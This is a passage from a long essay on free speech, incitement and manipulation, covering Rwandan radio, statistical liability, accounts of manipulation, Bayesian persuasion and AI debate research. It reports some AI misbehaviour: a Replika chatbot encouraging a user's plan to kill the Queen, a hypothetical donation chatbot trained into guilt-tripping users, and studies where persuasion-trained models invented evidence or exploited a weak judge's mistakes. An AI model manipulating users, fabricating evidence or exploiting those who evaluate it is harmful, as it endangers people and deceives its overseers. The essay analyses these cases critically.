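On balance, the Rwandan evidence supports the claim that broadcasts can increase mass violence, though it is uncertain by how much, but it is poor evidence about the phone-mast message. The study's estimate, combined with its average village population and Danning's figure that about 20% of people had reception, implies roughly one extra perpetrator for every twenty people within range, though some of those perpetrators lived outside it. That is several thousand times the rate in the arson example. RTLM also urged killing openly, apparently with the backing of a government that was already carrying it out. Some listeners may have been persuaded that Tutsis deserved to die, while others may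 have learned only that it was now safe to loot and dangerous to refuse to take part. To that extent the broadcasts were threats, which Scanlon never meant to protect.

Other research on radio suggests that average effects can hide large differences between places. Danning cites a study by Adena and colleagues, which found that Nazi broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong and reduced them where it had been weak. A sender who could tell these places apart would get far more violence from the same words. The US Supreme Court once treated an audience's susceptibility as relevant to guilt. In a 1919 case that Justice William Douglas recalled in his *Brandenburg* concurrence, it upheld a newspaperman's conviction because his paper circulated "in quarters where a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame". A publisher in 1919 might have found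 such readers by luck or local knowledge, but a sender can now use targeting software to look for them.

### The crossbow at Windsor

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged nineteen, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. Over the previous few weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it replied admiringly. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this wise, and it later assured him he could do it. Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, among others. In October 2023, in *R v Chail*, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

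The case shows that a commercial chatbot can plainly encourage someone to kill a named person without anyone at the company having written or chosen the words. It also shows that the length of time before a planned attack is a poor measure of the chance for others to argue against it. Chail had weeks to reconsider, but he spent many of those evenings in a conversation where nobody disagreed with him.

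The case does not show that the chatbot caused the attack. Earlier in 2021, before he opened the app, Chail had applied for police and military jobs that might have brought him near the royal family, and the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The encouragement may have strengthened a plan he already had, or he may have gone to Windsor without it. We cannot tell which from one case. We also cannot estimate *p* from it, because we would need to know how many other users described violent plans to a chatbot and then did nothing, perhaps because it discouraged them. Those cases mostly go unrecorded, unlike ones such as Chail's, which reach the courts and the newspapers.

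*Brandenburg* would be awkward to apply to an exchange like this one, because the words urged a crime but no person intended them to produce it. The sentencing court had to decide only how to sentence Chail. The makers' liability has been left to later suits against chatbot companies.

### Liability for statistical harm

If a water company let through a contaminant that made one customer in 100,000 seriously ill, it could not defend itself by pointing out that each customer was very likely to be fine. With half a million customers, it should expect five serious illnesses, and the law can hold it responsible for the total. People who argue for extending liability to persuasion apply the same reasoning to the phone-mast campaign. The campaign profits from the mailing, can calculate that some readers will probably turn violent, and could have sent a milder version, while the owners of the masts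 bear the harm from its choice.

American law once had a formula that suited this argument. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court asked whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. If the audience is large enough, even a small chance of inciting each person can make the harm likely, so the discount almost disappears. The Court used the formula to uphold the convictions of people who had agreed to teach Marxist doctrine. In his *Brandenburg* concurrence, Justice Douglas called the result a political trial and described the threats in such cases as "often loud but always puny".

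Proof would be a problem even for a court that accepted the comparison with the water company. Suppose twenty masts would have burned anyway, and the message raises the number to twenty-five. The message then caused a fifth of the fires, but the owner of any one mast can show only a 20% chance that it caused theirs, which falls short of the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Yanagizawa-Drott likewise attributes one prosecution in ten to the radio without identifying anyone it turned into a killer. Mill would probably not have accepted such proof as grounds for punishment. In a footnote about calls to assassinate tyrants, he allowed punishment only if someone had then acted and the act was at least probably connected to the call.

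The main objection is that liability based on totals would cover far too much. A news report of a shooting might move one viewer in ten million to imitate it. With fifty million viewers, the expected number of imitators is five, the same as for the phone-mast message. A sermon on divine punishment or a sympathetic novel about a terrorist could reach that total given enough time and a large enough audience. Any text is dangerous by this measure if it is popular enough, so the law would fall most heavily on the most popular speakers. Publishers would have to judge each text by how their least stable readers might react to it. Holmes's remark that "every idea is an incitement", which Douglas quoted, was made in defence of letting revolutionaries speak, but as a rule for assigning damages it would expose nearly all speech to liability.

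A narrower rule could avoid some of this by holding senders liable only if they chose a version after learning that it led to violence, when another version would have made the same case with less violence. Preachers and novelists would rarely be liable, because they don't run trials and usually have only one version. A newspaper that tests its headlines might be liable if it kept an alarming one after reports of attacks. The rule would also give campaigns a reason not to find out whether their messages lead to violence, and since violence is so rare, most could truthfully say they didn't know. It would work best against a sender who had been told of particular attacks and kept sending the message. That sender is already close to the kind of speaker incitement law was meant to reach, and a court could hold them responsible without treating every large audience as a mob.

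## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Most campaigns that exploit people's tiredness or fear lead to a purchase, a donation or a vote. These acts are lawful, so the law of incitement does not cover the campaigns. Someone who wants to restrict such campaigns and still keep the free speech principle might say that it protects persuasion but not manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Scanlon's 1972 argument allows this distinction, because he defended speech that moves people by giving them what they take to be good reasons. But officials and courts would need a way to tell persuasion from manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

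Calling an influence manipulative also leaves open whether it is wrong. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find out where she has hidden a bomb. This looks like manipulation, but few people would want him to stop.

### Five messages to one voter

Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line. A campaign that objects to the cost wants a resident called Maria to vote against it, and could send her any of five messages.

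- The *subliminal cue* is the word "danger", which flashes over a picture of a tram in an online video, too briefly for her to notice. Real cues of this kind probably do very little, but suppose that this one works.
- The *one-sided dossier* describes ten tram projects that went over budget. Every statement in it is true, and it leaves out all the projects that kept to theirs.
- The *tired-hour message* makes a short, fair case against the tram. The campaign sends it at twenty to midnight because data from Maria's phone suggest that she is most tired then and least likely to question it.
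- The *flood* comes from a chatbot that makes fifty accurate claims in ten minutes, more than she could check in a day.
- The *tailored argument* points out that the tram would replace the bus her mother takes to hospital and make the journey half an hour longer. The argument is sound, and it gives Maria a good reason to vote no. The organisers care nothing about the bus, and they chose this argument only because their software predicted that it would work on her.

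### Five accounts of manipulation

The simplest account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The subliminal cue fits, because it changes Maria's vote without giving her anything to think about. A strict reading covers little else, since she reads and considers the other four messages. It even misses guilt trips and nagging, whose targets usually know what is happening and think about whether to give in. A looser version counts any non-rational influence. It includes the tired-hour message, and the flood if the number of claims sways her more than their content. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also includes a gruesome picture from which a smoker learns nothing new, and a smart suit at a job interview. We could treat fitting emotions as part of reason, but then we would have to say which emotions fit, which the definition was supposed to help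 us decide.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone a *faulty mental state*, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention to something other than what matters most for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago induces all three in Othello. Noggle judges these faults by the manipulator's own standards, so it matters whether the campaign thinks it is leading Maria astray. The subliminal cue is manipulative because it frightens her about safety when the campaign's real objection is the cost. The dossier is manipulative if its compilers know that the missing projects matter, but an enthusiast who thought them irrelevant could compile the same dossier innocently. The flood is manipulative if the campaign wants her to feel surer than it thinks she should.

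The message sent when Maria is tired is harder to classify, because the campaign wants her agreement and may not care whether she reaches it carelessly. The philosopher Michael Klenk raises this problem in *Interpersonal Manipulation* with the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat it, and any lapse in their reasoning is a side effect.

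Another account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that refusing would be upsetting. None of the five messages works like this, unless Maria agrees with the chatbot just to make it stop. The account would be more relevant to a companion chatbot that acted hurt whenever its user tried to leave. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that both lead people into mistakes. He counts giving in to nagging as a mistake because the person acts against their own better judgement.

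*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as *hidden influence*. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The message timed for when Maria is tired fits this definition well, because she can see the argument but not why it arrived at midnight. The paper cites a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell when teenage users felt "stressed" or "anxious". The company said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but didn't deny having the ability.

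The dossier counts as hidden influence if it looks like an impartial report, but probably not if the campaign's logo is on the cover. The flood of claims is visible, although Maria may not realise how much their number affects her. In the tailored argument the selection is hidden, but caring about one's mother is not obviously a weakness, although Susser and colleagues list personal hopes and fears among the things that others can use to steer us.

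Critics of the view that manipulation must be hidden object that many manipulators hide nothing. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes the aim clear. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying and failing to do so covertly, and that anyone who notices an influence can take it into account. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it doesn't fit the teenager. Klenk concludes in *(Online) Manipulation* that hiddenness cannot be the defining feature of manipulation.

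On Klenk's own account, manipulators are *indifferent to reasons*. A persuader picks a message because it will help the listener see reasons for doing something, while a manipulator picks whatever works. One way to apply this account is to ask whether the sender would still have chosen the message if it had shown the listener no reasons. The campaign would have kept the subliminal cue, the midnight timing and the flood, because it chose them for their effect. It would also have replaced the tailored argument with a picture of a kitten if the software had predicted that the picture would win more votes. So the tailored argument is manipulative too, even though the argument Maria receives is sound.

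Applied to the five messages, the accounts give roughly these verdicts, with the bypassing account in its strict form.

| Message | Bypasses reason | Faulty mental state | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal cue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided dossier | No | If compilers know the omissions matter | No | If it looks impartial | If chosen only for effect |
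| Tired-hour message | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flood of claims | No | If meant to make her too sure | Only if she agrees to end it | Probably not | Yes |
| Tailored argument | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The subliminal cue is the case closest to being agreed on, but it is also the message least likely to work in real life. A free speech principle that withheld protection only from influence that strictly bypasses reason would still protect almost everything campaigns do. If the principle withheld protection from everything that is manipulative on Klenk's account, the state could restrict a true and relevant argument because of how the sender came to choose it.

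### When every sentence is true and relevant

Several philosophers think the sender's reasons for choosing an argument matter. Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. Gorin thinks she manipulates the voters, and Klenk (2024) agrees in *Rethinking Manipulation*. Claudia Mills explains the objection to manipulation by saying that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". On this view, a bad argument would serve the politician equally well if it influenced the voters as much.

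In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Colin Marshall finds a version of this problem even in some well-meant persuasion. He assumes that people hold on to many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends or thinking well of themselves. In his view, a persuader who quietly shapes a message around those reasons is using them as "puppet strings". His main example is a canvassing method studied by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters, for instance about being treated badly for being different. Conversations of about ten minutes slightly reduced hostility towards transgender people and undocumented immigrants, and the effect lasted for months.

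Marshall thinks the method is manipulative on its face because canvassers seem open-minded when they are not, and because they treat the voter as a psychological subject instead of a fellow reasoner. He accepts that protecting vulnerable people may justify it, though canvassers might still owe the voter something afterwards. Informed consent could remove the problem, but it is hard to obtain because the method works partly by keeping voters from feeling that anyone is trying to manipulate them. His objection applies less clearly to the tailored argument. The campaign treats Maria as a psychological subject, but it need not mislead her if it says openly who it is and what it wants.

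The opposing view considers only what happens to the listener's reasoning. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse by objective standards, rather than by the manipulator's. Suppose a neighbour who worries about bus passengers sends Maria the campaign's argument, word for word. She learns the same facts, has the same reasons to vote no, and has the same interest in hearing the argument whoever sends it. It would be strange to say that the message compromises her judgement only when it comes from the campaign. If a government kept the argument from her because of the campaign's motives, hoping to protect her reasoning, she would lose a good reason for her vote.

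The dossier shows why selection can still matter on this view. Suppose towns have built a hundred tram lines and thirty went over budget. If Maria takes the ten projects in the dossier for a random sample, she will conclude that nearly all trams overrun, because the chance of drawing ten overruns at random from those hundred is only about two in a million. If she knows that the campaign looked for overruns and left out everything else, she can conclude only that at least ten exist. What she may reasonably infer from the same sentences depends on how the campaign chose them. The campaign makes her reasoning worse by hiding the selection, even though it states nothing false.

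Personal targeting can do the same with fewer facts. The campaign might tell commuters that the tram will be packed at eight in the morning, and tell retired taxpayers that it will run three-quarters empty at midday. Both forecasts may be accurate and relevant, but the commuters may conclude that the tram will be too small, and the taxpayers that nobody will use it. If a newspaper advertisement made both claims side by side, readers could more easily see that they suggest conflicting conclusions.

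The tailored argument doesn't depend on selection in this way. Maria can look up the bus route and the journey time, and what she finds will give her the same reason to vote no however the campaign chose the argument. If the campaign left out something that outweighs the longer journey, such as a new clinic on the tram route, the fault lies in that omission. If nothing important is missing, the tailoring hasn't harmed her reasoning. She still has good reason to check the next message carefully, because the campaign would have used a worse argument if it had tested better.

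A message whose true and relevant content was selected for effect is manipulative, in a sense that should remove its protection, if the listener would draw a different conclusion knowing how the sender selected that content. Selection for effect is not enough by itself. The standard concerns the listener's reasoning, but applying it requires evidence about the sender's process, which a campaign's testing records could supply.

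Klenk could reply that motive matters when judging the campaign, even if it doesn't matter when deciding whether to protect the message. That seems right, but judging campaigns by motive would also condemn much ordinary advertising. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he says that a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care about its readers. But if the marketer would happily have used a picture of a sunset had it sold more, the poster seems to fail Klenk's test.

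### Locating intent in a trained system

For Susser and colleagues, a manipulator must intend to influence someone covertly, and in Noggle's 1996 account the manipulator must be trying to lead someone astray. When the messages come from a trained system, it can be hard to find anyone who fits either description. Suppose a charity trains a chatbot to raise donations. The chatbot produces many replies, software scores each conversation by how much the user gives, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If people give more when the chatbot hints that they have let it down, such hints will become common. As with the phone-mast campaign, perhaps nobody in charge wanted this effect or read the messages that produced it. An investigator could not find an aim to make people feel guilty by reading the model's internal numbers. Some models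 write out their working before they reply, and a plan might appear there, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that the model had no such aim.

People's intentions are not always clear either. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, and they do, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of the aim. The charity could be similarly reckless if it set the chatbot a target and never checked how the chatbot was trying to reach it.

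In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation by function rather than intention. He argues that a recommender system, the software behind an engagement-driven feed, can have the function of holding people's attention whatever its designers intended. If it offers someone an extremist video, it selects the video to hold their attention, not to reveal any reason to watch it. That makes the system manipulative on his account, although he admits this risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, so even a clear explanation of long division may be shaped by what users liked. If users like explanations that help them understand, the training indirectly favours revealing reasons, but someone applying Klenk's account would have to decide whether that is enough to avoid manipulation.

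The legal researcher Inyoung Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence that an AI system exerts on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. This definition does not require intent. It has six elements. The user's beliefs or behaviour must change, and the change must come mainly from interacting with the AI. The user must lack full awareness of the influence or informed consent to it. The mechanisms are subtle, such as exploiting a bias or adapting to the user's habits. The effect may build up over repeated conversations, and the system can influence many people at once.

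Cheong's definition suits systems that many people help to build, because it lets an investigator start from the effect. A training data supplier, a developer and an operator may each contribute to an effect that none of them wanted. But nobody is fully aware of everything that influences them in a conversation, so a strict reading of the definition could cover a patient, friendly history tutor whose manner makes pupils more willing to believe the textbook. The definition would also miss a chatbot that nagged openly. Cheong excludes people who use AI-generated content to deceive others, so the definition would not cover a campaign that had a model write a deceptive dossier and posted it to Maria.

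### What manipulation does to people, and who gets to say so

Cheong contrasts this definition with an earlier one by Helen Norton, an American legal scholar. As Cheong summarises her, Norton defines manipulation as covertly influencing a listener's decisions for the speaker's advantage. She argues that it harms people differently from coercion and deception. Coercion is forceful and obvious, and deception misstates the facts. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people think, feel or behave, and need not involve a threat or a false claim. Laws against threats and fraud therefore do not cover it, and Norton thinks the harm is serious enough to justify some carefully drawn regulation.

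The tired-hour message is an example of what she means, since it neither threatens Maria nor lies to her. Susser and colleagues describe the harm in such cases as a loss of self-authorship. People who find out later feel "played" because they acted without understanding what was influencing them. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* adds a public harm, since manipulation appears to undermine the consent that gives democratic governments their legitimacy.

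Other philosophers doubt that manipulation reduces people's control over their lives. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that courtship would be worse without some of it. A reply to Susser and colleagues, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy. Sophie Gibert goes further and holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In the tired-hour case that right might be privacy, because the campaign used data from Maria's phone to work out when she was tired. Such a right is harder to identify in the case of the flood, which uses accurate claims and need not use private data. Either the flood wrongs Maria in a way that no other right explains, as Norton's argument would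 suggest, or it does not wrong her.

Another objection is that people often use the word "manipulation" for persuasion they dislike. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called a number of sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire replied that they had inferred manipulation from the fact that consumers made choices the two economists thought irrational. She saw this as "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than the authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her point as a warning, whether or not she is right about the book. People who lose a referendum may be tempted to make the same mistake, because it is easier to believe that the other side's voters were manipulated than that they disagreed.

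Some definitions make it easier than others to call a campaign manipulative just because one disagrees with it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) accepts that no single definition exists, and proposes that manipulation is influence that fails to respect someone's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. An official could apply that to almost any effective campaign for the other side. Definitions that depend on what counts as a good reason or a fitting emotion have a similar weakness. The hidden-influence account does better. Its test is whether Maria could easily have discovered why a message reached her at midnight, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone thinks she should vote.

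Shlomo Cohen, who published a book on manipulation in 2025, doubts that manipulation has a sharp boundary. He thinks influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, and that manipulation is not typically bad, since it includes much of the tact that puts nervous people at ease. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can leave the definition unsettled, identify the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Maria's complaint would then be that the campaign chose its moment because she was tired. The campaign's records could show whether this is true, and people on both sides of the tram vote could accept the answer.

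## Whether open argument still favours truth and self-government

A town could vote on its tram line in the false belief that trams nearly always go over budget, even if its campaigners had never manipulated anyone. Defenders of free speech usually reply that open argument tends to correct such mistakes. They draw on Mill's argument from human fallibility and on the later idea of a marketplace of ideas, but the two rest on different assumptions about what persuades people.

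Mill's argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who suppresses an opinion might be wrong about it.
2. People have good grounds for relying on a belief only if others have been free to challenge it and have failed to refute it.
3. Suppressing the opposing opinion prevents that challenge, so it also takes away the suppressor's grounds for confidence.
4. So nobody should suppress an opinion on the ground that it is false.

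None of these steps requires true opinions to be more persuasive than false ones. Step 2 assumes that challenges sometimes expose errors, since otherwise surviving them would prove nothing. But a few careful people can expose an error while most of the public goes on believing it. Mill dismissed the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution as a pleasant falsehood. He thought truth's real advantage was that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can survive.

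The marketplace claim is a prediction about what the public will come to believe, and it fails if false messages persuade people as well as true ones. Holmes's test of truth in *Abrams* was a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". A campaign that tries a hundred versions of a message can make it more widely accepted without making it truer, so acceptance would partly reflect how well the campaign tested its messages.

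In *The Connected City of Ideas* (2024), the philosopher Robert Simpson points out that the phrase "marketplace of ideas" does not appear in *On Liberty*. He sees little reason to expect free speech to lead reliably to truth, because people in a market buy what they like. He still thinks it would be a mistake to let officials choose for them, because officials are as fallible as everyone else and work through central bureaucracies that easily misjudge complicated questions. The failure of the marketplace claim would therefore weaken the case for free speech without making censors more reliable.

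### The prosecutor who has to tell the truth

How badly open argument can go wrong depends partly on how well listeners reason. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) work out how far a persuader can move a listener who reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. He and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. He must report the full results, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

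If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. He gets the most convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

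The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70.

No cleverer test would get him more than 60 convictions. Evidence can raise or lower a rational listener's belief, but the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must equal the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to leave her more convinced on average, she would have reason to be more convinced already. Let *p* be her initial belief in guilt, *t* the belief at which she convicts, and *c* the chance that the evidence gets her there. When it does, her belief is at least *t*, and otherwise it is at least zero. Her average belief is therefore at least *c* ×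 *t*, and since that average equals *p*,

*c* ≤ *p* / *t*

With *p* at 0.3 and *t* at 0.5, the cap is 60%. If the judge needed to be 90% sure, the cap would be about 33%. If her initial belief already reached her threshold, she would convict without any evidence, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by designing the evidence, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes.

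A high threshold protects the innocent especially well. A judge who convicts only when she is 95% sure convicts at most one innocent person for every nineteen guilty ones. If 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, she convicts fewer than two of the 70 innocent ones, or about 2%.

The formula has no term for the persuader's intelligence, so the cap applies to every persuader. Sending more messages does not raise the cap, because a rational listener treats a thousand messages as one long investigation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a violent act is justified, and would commit it only if they were at least 95% sure. By their own estimate, no way of designing the evidence has more than about a 1% chance of persuading them.

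The cap is an average over true and false claims, so someone with a true claim and good evidence may succeed every time. It also applies only to persuasion about facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader cannot pay the listener or change what is at stake for her. A prosecutor who made the judge care less about convicting innocent people would lower her threshold for conviction and so raise the cap.

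### Twenty heads out of a hundred

The cap protects the judge because she knows how the prosecutor produced his evidence and can reason correctly about it. A listener who lacks that knowledge can end up much further from the truth without hearing a false statement.

Suppose a man knows that a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 60% of the time, and he thinks the two equally likely. The coin is in fact fair. A persuader who wants him to think it is biased flips it 100 times and gets 50 heads. Without faking any flips, the persuader shows him only 20 of those heads. The man takes them for a random sample. A head is 1.2 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one, so he multiplies his odds that the coin is biased by 1.2 for each head, or by about 38 in total. He is now 97% sure that it is biased.

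If he had known that the persuader would show him twenty heads whenever there were twenty to show, he would have learned almost nothing from them, because either coin almost always produces at least twenty heads in a hundred flips.

The same hundred flips can lead him to very different conclusions, depending on which ones he sees.

| Flips shown to the listener | Where he ends up, starting from even odds |
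|---|---|
| 20 heads | 38 to 1 that the coin is biased |
| 20 tails | 87 to 1 that it is fair |
| 20 heads and 5 tails | 13 to 1 that it is biased |
| 20 heads and 20 tails | 2.3 to 1 that it is fair |
| All 100 flips | 7.7 to 1 that it is fair |

The persuader could have made the listener nearly certain of either answer. This is the hardest case for Scanlon's claim about the listener's judgement.

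The cap on how often he can be persuaded no longer holds for him either. If he started out thinking there was a 1% chance that the coin was biased, and would act once he thought the chance was 50%, a rational version of him could be persuaded at most 2% of the time. But seeing thirty selected heads would raise his estimate to 71%, and a fair coin almost always lands heads at least thirty times in a hundred tosses.

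So the danger comes from hidden selection together with limited reasoning, and fixing only one may not be enough. Even if someone told the man that there had been a hundred flips, he would still have to ask why he had seen only heads and work out how much to discount them. Readers of the one-sided dossier about tram projects have the same problem, and they also don't know how many projects there are. Testing makes the problem worse, because a campaign that measures responses can find the selections that people fail to discount, even if nobody at the campaign knows why they fail.

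### What a rival can put right

At its best, counterspeech can undo the damage without teaching the listener how he was misled. If someone who wants the man to think the coin is fair shows him twenty tails, the man ends up leaning towards the truth, though he still doesn't know that both persuaders selected their evidence.

Economic theory gives some support to this hope. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) shows that adding competitors tends to increase the information revealed, provided each can run any test they like. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models evenly matched rivals who each promote their own proposal to one listener. They disclose more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit. In the laboratory experiment reported in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*,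 people playing a lone persuader used a misleading test much as the prosecutor does, while two competing persuaders together revealed more than one did. But the listeners in these models reason perfectly and have time to consider everything, and the persuaders start out evenly matched. With an ordinary listener, whether competition helps depends on three conditions.

*Equal access* lets an opponent supply the evidence that the first persuader left out. The opponent needs the full evidence to do this, as well as a way to reach the same listener and some reason to suspect that the listener has seen only the favourable part. Critics get no such warning when messages are private, and if a campaign sends a thousand different versions, they may answer one that most of its targets never received.

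*Equal skill* means each side finds its best evidence and presents it equally well. If the opponent shows only five tails against the twenty heads, the man still thinks the coin is probably biased, at odds of 13 to 1.

*Attention* matters even when both sides have equal access and skill. Suppose the coin had been biased and had landed heads 60 times. The full record would then favour bias by about 7.5 to 1. But the opponent could find twenty tails to set against twenty heads, and a man who saw only those forty flips would lean towards the fair coin, just as he would if the coin were fair. Equal time therefore protects him from a one-sided campaign, but he would have to look at many more of the flips to find out which side is right.

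### Debates before weaker judges

Some AI researchers have tested counterspeech under nearly ideal conditions while looking for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposal is to have two equally capable systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge reads both sides at equal length, and each side answers the other's claims.

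*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an early test in which pairs of language models argued for different answers to a question. Only the models, not the judges, had the information needed to answer it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that when the same researchers used a lone advocate, judges agreed more often with stronger advocates and were less accurate as a result.

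This suggests that persuasive skill can become a help rather than a danger when the persuader faces a rival. But the debaters had information that the judges lacked, so the one with the right answer could often show decisive evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a later study, which included mathematics, coding and logic, found smaller advantages for debate over a lone advocate. In a review of this research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report that debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters have no private information.

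Political argument is usually closer to this second case, because voters arrive with opinions and can look up most of the facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims 6.9% more accurately after a debate and 1.3% less accurately after hearing from a single AI advocate.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Two copies of one AI model then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41% to 58%. Among those who questioned a single advocate instead, the share went from 51% to 49%.

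Guessing would score 50%, so some of that rise might mean only that the debate had made people doubt their mistaken beliefs. Accuracy was 61% when the results included a further group who read debates before discussing them, so people do seem to have moved slightly towards the truth. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

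AI judges did worse. Most showed no significant change in accuracy when they judged without beliefs planted by the researchers. One improved from 85% to 90%, while a small open model fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In panels of different models, those in the minority abandoned wrong answers more often.

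A persuader trained without a rival can learn to invent evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor, a larger one played the juror, and nobody spoke for the defence. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far it raised the juror's belief in guilt. With stubborn jurors, who began with a 10% belief in guilt, training raised one model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. By the end of training, the prosecutor was also inventing more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one.

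If 10% had been an accurate starting belief for those trials, a rational juror who knew how the prosecutor worked would have finished at 10% on average. The AI jurors finished at about 96%. Human jurors might have been more suspicious, so the experiment is better evidence of what this kind of training rewards than of how easily people are fooled. The model learned to make things up under a reward that did not distinguish invention from logic. Logical appeals also went with larger shifts in belief, so the reward did not specifically favour dishonesty.

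A rival reduces this problem but does not remove it. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debaters trained to argue before a weak AI judge made it more accurate in mathematics, but also learned to exploit its mistakes. The experiments as a whole support counterspeech when it comes from an equally skilled opponent and reaches someone willing to read both sides, as the participants had agreed to do. We can learn much less from them about voters who see one message and never see the reply.

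### Who supplies the arguments

Democratic self-government needs more than true beliefs. A town could vote for the right tram line and still fall short of Meiklejohn's ideal of the town meeting if one company had supplied nearly all the arguments voters heard.

*Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), by the philosopher Robin McKenna, sets aside lies and bad actors and considers companies that use AI to give people genuine arguments for conclusions the companies endorse. Accepting a good argument from a chatbot is not irrational, but McKenna worries about the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on the media, universities, think tanks and one another for a fair sample of what different sides could say. Writing and spreading arguments used to take a lot of work, which limited how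 much anyone could contribute. AI can produce huge numbers of them within minutes, but very few companies have the money and expertise to build the leading models. Those companies could therefore come to decide which arguments most people hear.

This is the coin example again, with good arguments in place of heads. Each argument may deserve some weight, but listeners who mistake the arguments they hear for a fair sample will misjudge how strong each side's case is.

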